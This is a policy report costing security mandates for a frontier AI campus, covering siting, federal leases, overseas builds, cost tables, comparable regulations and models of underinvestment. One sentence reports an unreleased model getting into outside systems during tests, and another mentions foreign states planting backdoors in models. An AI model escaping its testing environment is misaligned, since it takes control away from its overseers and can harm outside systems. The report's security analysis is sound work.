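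Suppose the model facility's buildings, substations and yards fill a 300-acre square. A 500-foot setback from public roads and neighbors on every side would raise the total to about 490 acres, and a 1,000-foot setback would raise it to about 720. At an illustrative $50,000 an acre, the larger setback would add $21 million, or 0.05 percent of the campus's price. Finding an unbroken parcel that large next to a strong power supply would be harder than paying for the land.

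The mandate would rule out small parcels beside roads. One of the two tracts that the Energy Department offered developers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covers 95 acres at a highway intersection, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. If the tract were square, it would be about 2,000 feet on a side, and a 1,000-foot setback from every edge would leave almost nothing to build on. Any adjoining government land could provide part of the setback.

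Control of neighboring land could also reduce the cost of the building. Radio signals weaken with distance, so government specialists consider how much surrounding land a site controls when they decide how much shielding a room for classified work needs. Shielding accounts for about $590 million of the $2.0 billion premium on the model facility's halls, far more than the price of several hundred acres. The SL5 draft calls for shielding in every Red Zone, so a regulator would have to accept distance as a partial substitute before an operator could save this way. Distance would not help against a receiver that an insider hid inside the fence.

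Permanent staffing limits the choice of site less than construction labor does. The SL5 draft allows protected offices far from the data center, for example in San Francisco, so researchers would not have to move. Guards, technicians and escorts would have to live nearby. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) forecasts 600 permanent jobs and 8,000 construction jobs for a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Kentucky. A small city could fill the permanent jobs even if a mandate doubled their number, but finding enough builders who can pass background checks would be much harder in a region with few people.

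Air defense favors sites near military bases that already have it, or clusters of campuses that one battery could cover. However, a cluster gives an attacker more to hit in one place. Distance from borders and coasts helps against missiles, but not against a small drone launched from a nearby truck. Brookings warns that even expensive defenses may not reliably stop sustained swarms of cheap drones or protect a campus's power supply.

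These features would rarely outweigh an earlier power connection. A site that came with all the extra guards a mandate required would save the model facility $24 million a year. That is equivalent to a one-time saving of about $185 million, or the cost of roughly six weeks of delay with the buildings idle. A mandate would therefore mostly rule out sites that are too small or too exposed, and the choice among the rest would still depend on power.

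### RAND's comparison of sites

RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) compares 17 Energy Department sites, two private data centers and three retired plants to find places that could power very large AI campuses by 2030. It uses five groups of criteria: energy supply, the energy system, supporting infrastructure, environmental factors, and governance and community considerations.

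Most sites showed moderate potential. Three ranked highest: Stargate, the OpenAI project in Texas; Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States assembles nuclear weapons; and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri, which makes non-nuclear parts for those weapons. All three are working sites with infrastructure in place, which fits RAND's conclusion that reusing existing infrastructure is key to meeting AI's power needs. RAND also found that regulation and local resources affect what is feasible.

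Security is not among the five groups, so the ranking mainly reflects where energy is available. Adding security would probably separate the top three. Pantex has guards and is surrounded by open country. The Kansas City campus is in a metropolitan area, which helps with hiring but leaves less room for a setback. Stargate's developers are already building, so stricter construction rules could force them to retrofit.

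Investment can also change a site's rating. In *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race*, Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues (2025) rated a former uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, and the Wansley power plant in the Southeast as having medium potential. They thought Energy Department investment could raise both to high. The department is now pursuing a data center at Portsmouth.

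### Federal land

In April 2025 the Energy Department identified 16 of its sites for AI data centers, and that fall it invited private proposals for four of them. Portsmouth is a separate project. The table gives the latest status announced by the department or its nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA 2026), or reported in the press.

| Site | Status |
|---|---|
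| Portsmouth, Ohio | The department was still completing a lease in August 2026 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield is to build and run a 1.8-gigawatt campus. In August the department was still completing the lease, and in July state regulators had yet to approve the power contract |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum entered negotiations in July 2026 for a 1-gigawatt data center |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | The department turned down all proposals for now |
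| Idaho National Laboratory | Applications closed in November 2025, and the department planned to announce its choices that December |

The department gave Pounds no reason for turning away from Oak Ridge beyond wanting to concentrate its resources on Portsmouth and Paducah.

Tenants bear almost all the costs at these sites. NNSA's *Request for Proposals* for Savannah River requires projects to be viable without government money beyond the land lease, although federal loans may be available. For Paducah, the Department of Energy's *Commercial AI & Energy Generation Infrastructure Program Request for Offer* required bidders to submit a security plan. The department offered no funding, only site services for which the tenant would reimburse it. *Department Of Energy Solicits Proposals For AI Data Centers And Co-located Power* (Morton, 2025) notes that the government offers all four sites "as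 is, where is" and that owners must build, operate and eventually dismantle their projects.

The clearest official statement on guards comes from an earlier Department of Energy program that offered Idaho land for clean energy projects. The department's *Idaho National Laboratory Cleanup to Clean Energy Request for Information* (2023) said that the laboratory secures the site as a whole, but developers must provide their own security unless they negotiate something else. If the AI leases follow that model, a tenant would be covered by the site's perimeter security but would still pay for its own fences, doors and response teams.

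Federal land offers protections that are hard to get elsewhere. Visitors need a badge to enter the Savannah River site. At Paducah, bidders must be majority American-owned, and the department reviews them for foreign influence. A tenant there needs the department's written consent before transferring rights to a foreign-influenced company. Private landowners near a data center face no such general check on whom they sell to.

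These protections fall well short of the SL5 draft. NNSA does not require security clearances for people working in a Savannah River tenant's own facility, while Thiergart and colleagues want the deepest vetting for anyone who enters a Red Zone unescorted. The government could write stricter terms into leases it has not yet signed. Savannah River leases can last up to 50 years, so security requirements left out at signing could be hard to add later.

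In 2025, IFP proposed that the government speed up permits and help finance power plants in "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, and that AI companies commit to strong security in return. An executive order President Biden issued that January had attached some security requirements to the use of federal land, but IFP considered them too weak, and President Trump revoked the order in July. IFP's proposal would use land and permits as a subsidy.

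Building on federal land could also be slow. The Department of Energy expects AI data centers to take 6 to 18 months to develop and one to two years to build, but Morton warns that federal environmental, historic preservation and cleanup rules could disrupt those schedules. The department expects construction at Paducah to finish in 2031, about five years after the announcement. Individual halls may open earlier, but the full campus would miss the 2028 to 2029 target for SL5 readiness.

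The strongest security argument against some federal sites is their nuclear work. CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* that an intruder looking for commercial AI secrets could also pick up intelligence about nuclear capabilities. The government might mistake ordinary industrial espionage for an attempt to scout nuclear systems and retaliate with less restraint. The prospect of such retaliation could deter some attackers. But as the laboratories' defenses improve, attackers have more reason to target weaker partners that share the data.

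CSIS was writing about AI companies sharing data and computers with nuclear laboratories, a closer relationship than renting land. A campus with its own fence, network and staff would avoid much of the shared digital risk, though spies who studied its guards or power supply might still learn something about the weapons site next door. This concern is greatest at Pantex, where weapons work continues, and smaller at Paducah, which stopped enriching uranium in 2013. A retired nuclear site with plenty of land and power would therefore be a better choice than an active weapons plant, even if the plant has more guards.

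### Keeping each training run at one site

Some companies could get around a power shortage by spreading one training run over several campuses. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would make that very difficult, because it confines each Weight Enclave to one facility and requires large transfers to be carried on encrypted drives.

During training, each group of chips works on different data, calculates how the weights should change, and combines its result with the other groups' results before the next step. These updates can be as large as the model. If the cap on outgoing data made copying the weights take a year, sending one full-size update to another campus would also take a year.

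Drives can carry plenty of data, but each delivery takes a long time. A courier who moves 100 terabytes once a day matches the average speed of a network link of about 9 gigabits per second. If a training step takes an illustrative 10 seconds, two campuses on one network could combine their results 8,640 times a day, but with a courier they could do it only once. Their copies of the model would drift apart between deliveries. Methods that let sites work independently for longer would help, but a full day is a very long time between updates.

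Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes, may tolerate the delay better. Much of the computing goes into running the model to produce attempts, and a distant site could do that with day-old weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest exchanging updates by drive once a day for this kind of training, but call the idea speculative. They also ask whether anyone could secure long-distance network links against a state, even with several encryptors in a row. If so, a future version of the standard might relax the rule.

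How much computing power a company can use for one training run depends on how the mandate defines "facility". If a facility is a whole campus, the company can train on everything it has there. If it is one building, and the model facility's gigawatt of servers is spread evenly over eight buildings, the largest enclave would have 125 megawatts. The buildings could not train a model together, because the cap would apply to traffic between them. A regulator who wanted to allow large training runs would have to define a facility as a campus and rely on alarmed cabling between its halls.

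Even with the broader definition, the rule favors a few very large sites over many medium-sized ones. A developer with four 250-megawatt campuses could use them for separate experiments or to serve different models, but not for one gigawatt-scale run. Available power therefore matters even more in choosing a site, and fewer places qualify. Concentrating more of a company's most valuable work at one site also makes that site more attractive to a saboteur.

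### Building abroad

A mandate that applied only in the United States would give companies a new reason to build elsewhere. IFP notes that cheap energy and sovereign wealth funds that can pay for construction already attract AI companies to the Gulf states. If encrypted computing slowed a training campus by 15 percent, the loss would be about $1.3 billion a year, more than twice the model facility's entire energy bill, so avoiding the mandate could save a company more than free electricity would.

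Many companies would stay in the United States for other reasons. Brookings reports that the country is among the fastest at getting power to new sites, despite its long queues. Building in the Gulf also exposes a campus to attacks like the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026. IFP argues that thieves are less likely to target American sites, and less likely to succeed there, because American intelligence agencies can do more to protect those sites.

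Brookings describes several risks of putting frontier campuses overseas. Thieves or saboteurs might reach the chips, data and weights. A host government could use its own laws to make a company disclose data or change how it operates, and even close allies have such powers. If much of American AI came to depend on foreign sites, the hosts could use that dependence as leverage in a dispute, and moving out would be expensive. Brookings has not yet estimated how likely these outcomes are, since the paper is the first in a planned series. Google's philanthropic arm funds the project, and Google builds data centers around the world.

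Brookings suggests asking which kinds of work can go to which countries, and under what conditions. A mandate could follow that approach by keeping the training of the strongest models in the United States or a few trusted countries, while letting companies serve less sensitive models from anywhere. Policymakers would still have to decide how the rules apply once a company operates outside the United States.

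One option is to require American developers to provide the same protection wherever they train a frontier model, so that moving abroad would save them nothing on security. The main weakness would be enforcement, because a host country might refuse to let American inspectors in or have privacy laws that prevent deep checks on local staff. The rule also would not cover a foreign developer using the same facilities.

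Another option is to apply the duty wherever the chips go. The United States requires an export license to send advanced AI chips to many countries, and the Commerce Department can attach conditions to the license. According to IFP, the government extended its chip controls to 43 more countries in 2023, many of them in the Middle East. A broader rule from January 2025 capped the number of chips that many foreign data centers could receive, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May.

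The Commerce Department has already attached security conditions to licenses. In November 2025 it approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each for the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Each allotment is at most about 6 percent of the chips in the model facility, if its 8,000 racks hold 72 each. A license for a frontier campus could require the same walls, vetting and isolation as a domestic mandate.

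The government has the most leverage before the chips ship. Afterward it can mainly threaten to refuse the next order, although that threat matters as long as data centers need new chips every few years. Combining the two options would cover most cases, because license conditions would apply to foreign operators that buy American chips and the duty on companies would apply to American developers that rent from those operators. Neither would apply to a foreign developer that trains on chips outside American control.

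## Adding up the bill and checking it against other industries

We can now add the estimates for the building, chips, staff and opening date into one total for the $40 billion model facility. In the low case, the campus has a small shielded enclave, runs well-tuned encrypted computing everywhere else, and finishes its security work while it waits for power. In the middle case, all the halls are shielded, the campus splits its capacity evenly between training models and running them for its own researchers, and it opens three months late. In the high case, every building is a shielded SCIF, encryption slows all the work as much as it slows training, researchers need 20 percent more pay, and installed chips wait six months for accreditation.

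| Added cost per year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and physical defenses | $15 million | $290 million | $700 million |
| Chips, software and encryptors | $50 million | $180 million | $180 million |
| Guards, vetting and other staff costs | $95 million | $250 million | $450 million |
| Lost computing capacity | $85 million | $810 million | $1,275 million |
| Delay, spread over the site's life | none | $55 million | $530 million |
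| **Total** | **about $245 million** | **about $1.6 billion** | **about $3.1 billion** |
| Share of the site's $8.5 billion yearly cost | 3% | 19% | 37% |
| Per chip-hour | 5 cents | 31 cents | 62 cents |
| One-time costs, including delay | $0.3 billion | $3.8 billion | $10.7 billion |
| Share of the $40 billion capital cost | 0.8% | 9% | 27% |

The table converts one-time costs into yearly ones at 13 percent for buildings and delay and 24 percent for chips, software and encryptors. The low case leaves out second technicians, secure offices for researchers and higher pay. The middle and high cases include the extra staff an air gap requires. Lost capacity is a yearly cost, so it does not appear in the one-time figures. In the middle case, it is equivalent to losing another $3.8 billion of the campus.

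The hourly figures assume 8,000 racks of 72 chips, the type of rack in Epoch AI's cost model. Those 576,000 chips provide about 5 billion chip-hours a year, and each chip-hour costs $1.68 without a mandate. If the chips were busy only 71 percent of the time, in line with the average load Epoch AI assumes, the middle case would add 44 cents to each hour a chip is in use.

Those amounts look smaller beside market prices. The rent Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in 2026 works out to about $5.30 per chip-hour, so the middle case of 31 cents would add 6 percent. Operators would find 31 cents much harder to absorb if rents fell close to the cost of ownership.

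Official prices support parts of the building and staff estimates, and benchmarks support the estimated loss from encryption, but the headcounts, the chip price increase and the length of the delay are illustrative assumptions. The high total requires every cost to come in high at once, which is unlikely if the causes are separate, but a strict regulator could push up several costs together.

### Which assumptions matter most

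The next table starts from the middle case, changes one assumption at a time, and shows the new yearly total.

| Assumption | Favorable value | Unfavorable value |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption loss of 1% or 15% | $0.9 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Small enclave, or every building shielded | $1.3 billion | $2.0 billion |
| No delay, or six months with chips installed | $1.5 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Low or high staff costs | $1.4 billion | $1.8 billion |
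| Researchers no slower, or 25% slower | $1.6 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Air gap that displaces no customers, or idles half the campus | $1.6 billion | $5.7 billion |

The air gap could cost more than everything else combined. The $5.7 billion is an upper limit, because the company could use the space for research. Still, a regulator who wants to control the cost should decide whether outside users may access protected models before debating physical security requirements.

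Encryption has the widest cost range in the main table, and its cost also depends on how long chips last. At Epoch AI's yearly cost for a site whose chips last three years, the same 9.5 percent loss would cost $1.2 billion instead of $810 million.

The main table leaves out the cost of slower research because the estimate depends on one newsletter author's guess about how much labor contributes to AI progress. Leaving it out almost certainly makes the total too low. A 10 percent slowdown would add $0.5 billion a year and bring the middle total to $2.1 billion.

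### One enclave, one campus or every campus

A mandate could cover only a 50-megawatt enclave within the campus, as long as protected weights never left it. Shielded construction would cost $15 million a year, software and encryptors $50 million, and a 5 percent loss from encryption $21 million. Guards, auditors and security specialists would cost about $95 million, nearly as much as for a whole campus. The total of roughly $180 million a year is a ninth of the middle figure for the whole campus.

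However, the enclave would cost 72 cents per chip-hour, more than twice as much as the fully shielded campus, because its fixed costs are spread over a twentieth as many chips. If restricted access left half the enclave idle, the unused capacity would cost another $210 million a year. A small enclave is therefore the cheapest way to protect a few valuable models, but it is expensive for large amounts of computing.

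If the mandate covered every large facility, the total cost would grow almost in proportion to the number of facilities. Ten campuses like the model facility would cost about $15.9 billion a year in the middle case. If five developers owned two campuses each, sharing software and researchers' offices between the two would save about $0.5 billion a year, or 3 percent. The other costs, including shielding, guards and lost capacity, would recur at each campus.

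Ten campuses at once would also need 15 million square feet of shielded halls, and the companies that build SCIFs might raise their prices.

### Three official forecasts

Governments have estimated the cost of security mandates for nuclear plants, data storage companies and data centers. No one seems to have published a comparison of any of these forecasts with what companies later spent. The forecasts can be used to check the method behind the table above, but not to find out how accurate such methods are.

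| Mandate | Who was counted | One-time cost each | Yearly cost each | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear security rule, 2009 | 65 sites | $1.8 million | $0.6 million | Regulator's estimates, including hours of work times hourly rates |
| Australian risk management rules, 2022 | More than 300 data storage operators | A$1.7 million | A$1.9 million | Submissions from the industry |
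| UK cyber security bill, 2025 | 64 data center operators | £0.1 million | £0.2 million | Earlier survey of other regulated companies |
| Model facility, middle case | 1 campus | $3.8 billion | $1.0 billion | Sum of parts |

**Nuclear plants.** After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, issued four security orders. They led to more guards and patrols, new barriers, vehicle checks farther from the reactor and deeper background checks. In 2009 the NRC made many of these requirements permanent and added new ones, such as cybersecurity programs and a second alarm station that would keep working if a single attack disabled the first.

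The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfit Analysis* estimates that the rule would cost the whole industry $115.7 million upfront and $38.7 million a year. Over 30 years, the total has a present value of $590 million at a 7 percent discount rate or $857 million at 3 percent. The NRC priced each task separately. For example, its *Regulatory Analysis of Final Power Reactor Security Requirements* estimates that writing one site's cyber security plan takes 172 hours of work by executives, managers, staff and clerks, and costs $19,200.

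These numbers are small mainly because the NRC counted only what the 2009 rule added to the earlier orders, leaving out the guards and barriers that plants had already added after 2001. That is the right way to judge the 2009 rule, but it does not show what the country's whole response to September 11 cost the plants. The American Action Forum, a think tank, puts security wages at $4.4 million per plant, more than seven times the yearly cost the NRC assigned to the rule.

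The same wage figure suggests that the model facility's guard costs may be too high. The middle case has 300 guards costing $30 million a year. The need to prepare for an armed assault does not seem to explain the difference, because nuclear plants must do so too. Any error would matter little, since the added guards make up only 1.5 percent of the middle case's total cost.

The nuclear industry's experience after 2009 is better evidence of how long security upgrades take than of what they cost. The NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) gave existing plants until March 31, 2010, to comply, about ten months after the rule took effect. By November 2009 the industry's trade group was asking for nine more months. According to the NRC's *Denial of Petition for Rulemaking*, the group's survey found that 24 of the 65 sites would seek exemptions from the deadline and 9 more were considering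 it. The provisions at issue included physical barriers and detection systems, the kind of work that also takes longest at an AI campus. A reactor with an exemption can keep selling power while builders finish a barrier, but a new campus that needs accreditation before it opens has no revenue until it is accredited.

Five years later, *NRC Needs to Improve Its Cost Estimates by Incorporating More Best Practices* (2014), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the NRC's procedures did not adequately support reliable estimates of what its rules cost. The nuclear industry had complained that the NRC's figure for a different measure, filtered vents proposed after the Fukushima accident, was inaccurate. GAO's finding is about procedures, so it does not show whether the 2009 security forecast was too high or too low.

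**Australian data storage.** Australia's critical infrastructure law requires operators to write and follow a plan for managing cyber, personnel, supply chain and physical risks. The Department of Home Affairs' *Regulation impact statement* (2022) estimated that data storage and processing companies would spend A$117 million to A$150 million upfront and A$297 million to A$402 million a year. Over ten years, that is about a quarter of the A$11.5 billion total for all covered industries reported in iTnews' *Industry faces close to $10bn in SoCI costs*.

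The department asked companies for their own estimates, which ranged from A$0.1 million to A$8 million a year per company, depending on the company's size and how good its risk management already was. Labor made up 85 percent of the yearly cost. Physical and natural hazards were the most expensive category. The department puts their share at 56.3 percent in its text and 45.8 percent in its table, and the dollar amounts support the lower figure.

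The averages are also hard to reconcile with the total. More than 300 operators at A$1.9 million each would spend at least A$570 million a year, almost twice the department's lower figure. Perhaps the companies that sent in numbers were larger than most.

The department then used a model of the whole economy to estimate the cost once operators passed on their expenses. The result was A$738 million a year, two and a half times the direct cost. To pay for itself, the mandate would have to prevent about eight incidents a year as costly as the 2021 ransomware attack on the IT company Kaseya.

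The rules took effect in February 2023. When the government proposed stricter rules for other industries in 2026, it still had no measured costs to work from. Instead, the Department of Home Affairs' *Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Program* (2026) took the 2022 forecast for those industries, A$574.5 million a year, and added 5, 10 or 15 percent. Data storage was not among them, so its forecast has not been updated.

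A formal review of the law was due by February 2028, but the government accepted an earlier independent review in its place, according to the Office of Impact Analysis, which assesses the government's analyses of new rules. The official letter certifying that review, *Post-Implementation Review* (2026), describes it as covering the law's impacts "to the extent that the available data allows". A summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, *Independent review of the SOCI Act*, reports that boards had become more aware of security but that the law was too complex and duplicated other rules. The government has since consulted on 21 changes, according to *SoCI Act 2.0* (Bloch, Rountree and colleagues, 2026), so the original forecast may soon no longer match the law.

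**British data centers.** Britain plans to bring data centers of at least 1 megawatt under its main cyber security law. The threshold would be 10 megawatts for data centers that companies run for their own use. The government's impact assessment, DSIT's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), estimates the cost at £118 million to £214 million over ten years in present value, with a central figure of £149 million. Each operator would spend about £114,000 on physical security in the first year and £181,000 to £211,000 a year on cyber security staff.

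DSIT, the British science and technology department, took those amounts from a 2022 survey of companies already covered by the law, such as energy, transport and water providers. It multiplied them by the number of operators, not the number of sites, so a company with ten large data centers counts the same as a company with one. This matters because ten operators earn 80 percent of the industry's revenue, according to the UK government.

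This forecast can't be checked against actual spending yet. Many of the bill's provisions need further legislation before they take effect, as Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains.

The model facility's costs are hundreds or thousands of times larger than those in any of the three forecasts. Part of the gap comes from size, since few of the operators counted in Australia or Britain own anything close to a $40 billion campus. Most of it comes from what the rules require, since none of the three mandates involves lining whole halls with radio shielding, isolating a company's network or running its main product on slower chips. A duty like Australia's would cost even the largest sites little. At A$8 million a year, the top of the range companies reported, it would add less than 0.1 percent to the model facility's yearly cost, though it would also do far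 less to stop a state attacker.

### How these forecasts go wrong

Mistakes about the baseline can make an estimate too high or too low. When the Australian government asked companies what the stricter 2026 rules would cost, some included investments they had already planned, which overstated the cost. When a government tightens security in steps, the cost can look too low because each step is compared only with the one before, as happened with the 2009 nuclear rule. For the model facility, the most important baseline question is how much encrypted computing the operator would have used anyway. If it would have run half its work that way, with the same slowdown, the middle total would fall from $1.6 billion to $1.2 billion.

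Many forecasts also omit delay and lost output. The British assessment includes neither for data centers, which may be reasonable for a law about plans, staff and incident reports. The same approach would count only the building, equipment and staff at the model facility, giving a middle total of $720 million, less than half the full figure.

Companies subject to a rule know the most about its cost, but they also have a reason to exaggerate it. In the 2026 Australian submissions, estimates of the initial cost of stronger cyber security ranged from A$500,000 to A$120 million per organization. The government concluded that it could not scale these estimates up to the whole country, partly because they came mostly from large companies with complicated systems. It instead added a round percentage to an old forecast, which produced a number that no one had observed. That forecast also came from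 industry submissions, so it may have the same bias.

AI has a similar problem. Several of the best measurements of encrypted computing come from companies that sell it, which have a reason to make the slowdown look small. An AI company that opposed a mandate would have a reason to publish high estimates. A regulator could avoid relying on either by paying an independent laboratory to test a full training run.

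Forecasts can also miss savings that come with experience. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, adapting the software removed almost all of the slowdown in running finished models. If similar work cut the performance loss in training to 4 percent, the model facility's middle total would fall to about $1.1 billion.

Learning lowers the cost of meeting a fixed standard, but security standards rarely stay fixed. Australia proposed its stricter rules about three years after the original ones took effect, and the NRC added requirements to its orders within a decade. If attackers improve as fast as defenders learn, an operator's security costs might never fall.

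### What the money protects

A mandate is worth its cost if the harm it prevents is at least as large. For theft, the yearly benefit is the harm from one theft multiplied by how much the mandate lowers the yearly chance of theft. The table shows how much harm one theft would have to cause for each version of the mandate to break even.

| Cut in the yearly chance of theft | Low ($245 million a year) | Middle ($1.6 billion) | High ($3.1 billion) |
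|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $25 billion | $160 billion | $310 billion |
| 10 percentage points | $2.5 billion | $16 billion | $31 billion |
| 30 percentage points | $0.8 billion | $5.3 billion | $10 billion |

There seems to be no published estimate of what a stolen frontier model is worth, so the available figures are rough substitutes. One is the cost of training, which a thief would save. A model that took three months of the whole campus would cost about $2.1 billion to train. But the owner would still have the model, and would lose only the customers and the lead that the thief took. The owner's loss could therefore be less than the training cost if the thief never competed for its customers, and more if the thief did.

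The estimate is much higher if we accept Aschenbrenner's judgment that American research secrets are worth as much to China as a computing cluster at least ten times larger. If China had a cluster the size of the model facility, one ten times larger would cost about $77 billion more each year to own and run. That figure measures what China would gain from stealing the secrets, which may differ from what everyone else would lose.

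Government estimates of the cost of attacks other than AI model theft are just as far apart. DSIT used about £1.1 million as the average cost of a cyber attack on a large information company. Australia's Department of Home Affairs cites modelling by the Australian Institute of Criminology in which a single cyber incident that relies on espionage and hits critical infrastructure could cost more than A$1 billion.

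With a 10-percentage-point cut in the yearly chance of theft, the middle mandate would not break even if a theft cost $2.1 billion, but would pay for itself almost five times over if a theft cost $77 billion. The low mandate would nearly break even at $2.1 billion. The case for a mandate much stronger than the low one therefore depends on harms beyond the cost of training, such as a rival state's military gains or the misuse of a model without its safety training. Those harms fall largely on people other than the owner and are the hardest to estimate.

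Timing adds to the uncertainty, because a stolen model loses value as newer ones appear. If a lead over rivals is worth $1 billion a month to the owner and lasts six months, a theft on the day of release could cost up to $6 billion, while one five months later could cost only $1 billion.

Sabotage is easier to value, since the owner can estimate its own losses. Shutting the model facility for six months would cost about $4.2 billion in idle equipment, so cutting the yearly chance of such an attack by 10 percentage points would be worth $420 million a year, about a quarter of the middle total. The middle mandate would provide only part of that benefit, because its guards, vetting and isolated networks would make sabotage by insiders and hackers harder, but it includes no blast protection or spare transformers.

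## Deciding who should pay

The middle estimate for the model facility is $1.6 billion a year. AI companies already have good reasons to guard their models, so the case for forcing them to spend that much depends on those reasons being too weak.

### Why companies spend too little

In the SL5 proposal published by IFP, RAND researcher Sella Nevo gives two reasons why AI companies spend too little on security. First, they bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromise. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, for example, the developer's peacetime profits would not change. Second, American AI companies compete so closely that a company would fall behind if it spent heavily on security when its rivals did not.

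In its series on AI infrastructure, IFP adds that private companies generally lack the expertise to defend against the most sophisticated attackers, so they need help from intelligence agencies as well as a reason to spend more.

Who should pay is a question of degree, because companies already have some reasons of their own to invest in security. Nevo grants that they have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property, and AI Lab Watch notes that a very secure company might become the US government's favorite supplier.

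### What companies say about their rivals

The best evidence that competition holds security back comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic admits this most openly in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July. The company describes a "collective action problem" in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on.

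Anthropic thinks the whole industry would probably need security of roughly SL4 once models can replace the few experts able to design new biological weapons, or can automate AI research. It does not promise to reach that level alone. For the weapons case, it promises protections at least as strong as its current standard, ASL-3. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic defined that standard in 2025 to exclude protection against state programs that specifically target the company. The gap between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it promises on its own is a direct sign of underinvestment in security.

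Some of Anthropic's promises depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors have strong safety measures, it will match them. If rivals are close behind and careless, it says it would strongly consider pausing but makes no firm promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that some of the industry-wide recommendations used to be Anthropic's own commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else releases one first. However, AI Lab Watch quotes an escape clause that was already in the 2025 policy.

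OpenAI has a similar clause with more conditions. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so the clause may not last.

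In 2025, Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on" whether others adopt similar ones, according to AI Lab Watch. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that Google's researchers also consider security recommendations effective only if the whole industry adopts them. Despite competition, Google raised its security level for misuse risks from SL2 to a new "2+" in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the new level adds protection against insiders and well-funded groups, but not against states.

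None of this proves that a company has used such a clause. Anthropic says that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

Companies also sometimes accept delays that their rivals do not. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would hold back its latest model for six weeks to strengthen its safeguards (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a delay to training, not release. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August, after an unreleased model got into outside systems during internal tests.

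In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that good behavior spreads. He writes that when job candidates tell a company they turned it down because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, that company almost always becomes more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it can counteract the commercial race to the bottom, which he accepts is real.

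This mechanism probably works less well for protection against theft. Both pauses were about misuse and about models acting without permission, which tend to become public and embarrass the developer. A state that copies a model has good reason to keep the theft secret. AI Lab Watch adds that a company cannot easily prove how secure it is, so job candidates and competitors cannot reward it for better security. Amodei himself now proposes legislation, which suggests that he does not expect setting an example to be enough.

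### How large the gap could be

The economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the standard model of security spending in 2002. A company starts with an expected loss of *vL*, where *v* is the chance of a breach and *L* is the damage it would do. Spending on security reduces the loss, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. In one version of the model, a company that spends *z* has a remaining expected loss of

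*vL / (az + 1)*

where *a* measures how well the money works. The company wants the smallest possible sum of spending and remaining loss, so it should keep spending until the next dollar prevents exactly one dollar of loss. That happens at

*z = (√(a·vL) − 1) / a*

Suppose the expected loss is $1 billion and *a* is 0.1 per $1 million, so the first $10 million halves the loss. The company's best choice is to spend $90 million, which cuts its expected loss to $100 million.

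In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended the model to harm that falls on outsiders. The formula stays the same, but *L* now includes everyone's losses. If the total is four times the company's own losses, the best amount to spend is $190 million. A company that correctly weighs only its own losses spends $100 million less.

The gap depends heavily on how well the money works:

| Spending that halves the expected loss | Best for the company | Best for society |
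|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $90 million | $190 million |
| $100 million | $216 million | $532 million |
| $1 billion | nothing | $1 billion |

In the last row, the company's first dollar of security spending prevents only a dollar of its own losses, so it has no reason to start spending. Defending against a top state is probably closer to the last row than the first, since Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with a budget of up to $1 billion.

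The same formula can account for competition between companies. If each dollar spent on security costs the company another dollar in lost business, the best amount for it to spend in the first row falls from $90 million to about $61 million. A mandate that covered all its domestic rivals would remove most of that penalty because they would all slow down together, though competitors abroad would still gain.

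### Where the model breaks down against a state

Gordon and Loeb assume that every dollar buys some safety. Protection against a determined state may instead have a threshold, below which spending achieves nothing. An operator that paid for walls but didn't vet its staff, for example, might be no safer. Suppose that stopping a particular state takes at least $1.5 billion, and that spending this much removes 90 percent of the loss. The company would avoid only $0.9 billion of its own losses, so it would spend nothing. Society would avoid $3.6 billion, which justifies the full cost. A modest increase in spending would be worse than none, because it would cost money without stopping the state.

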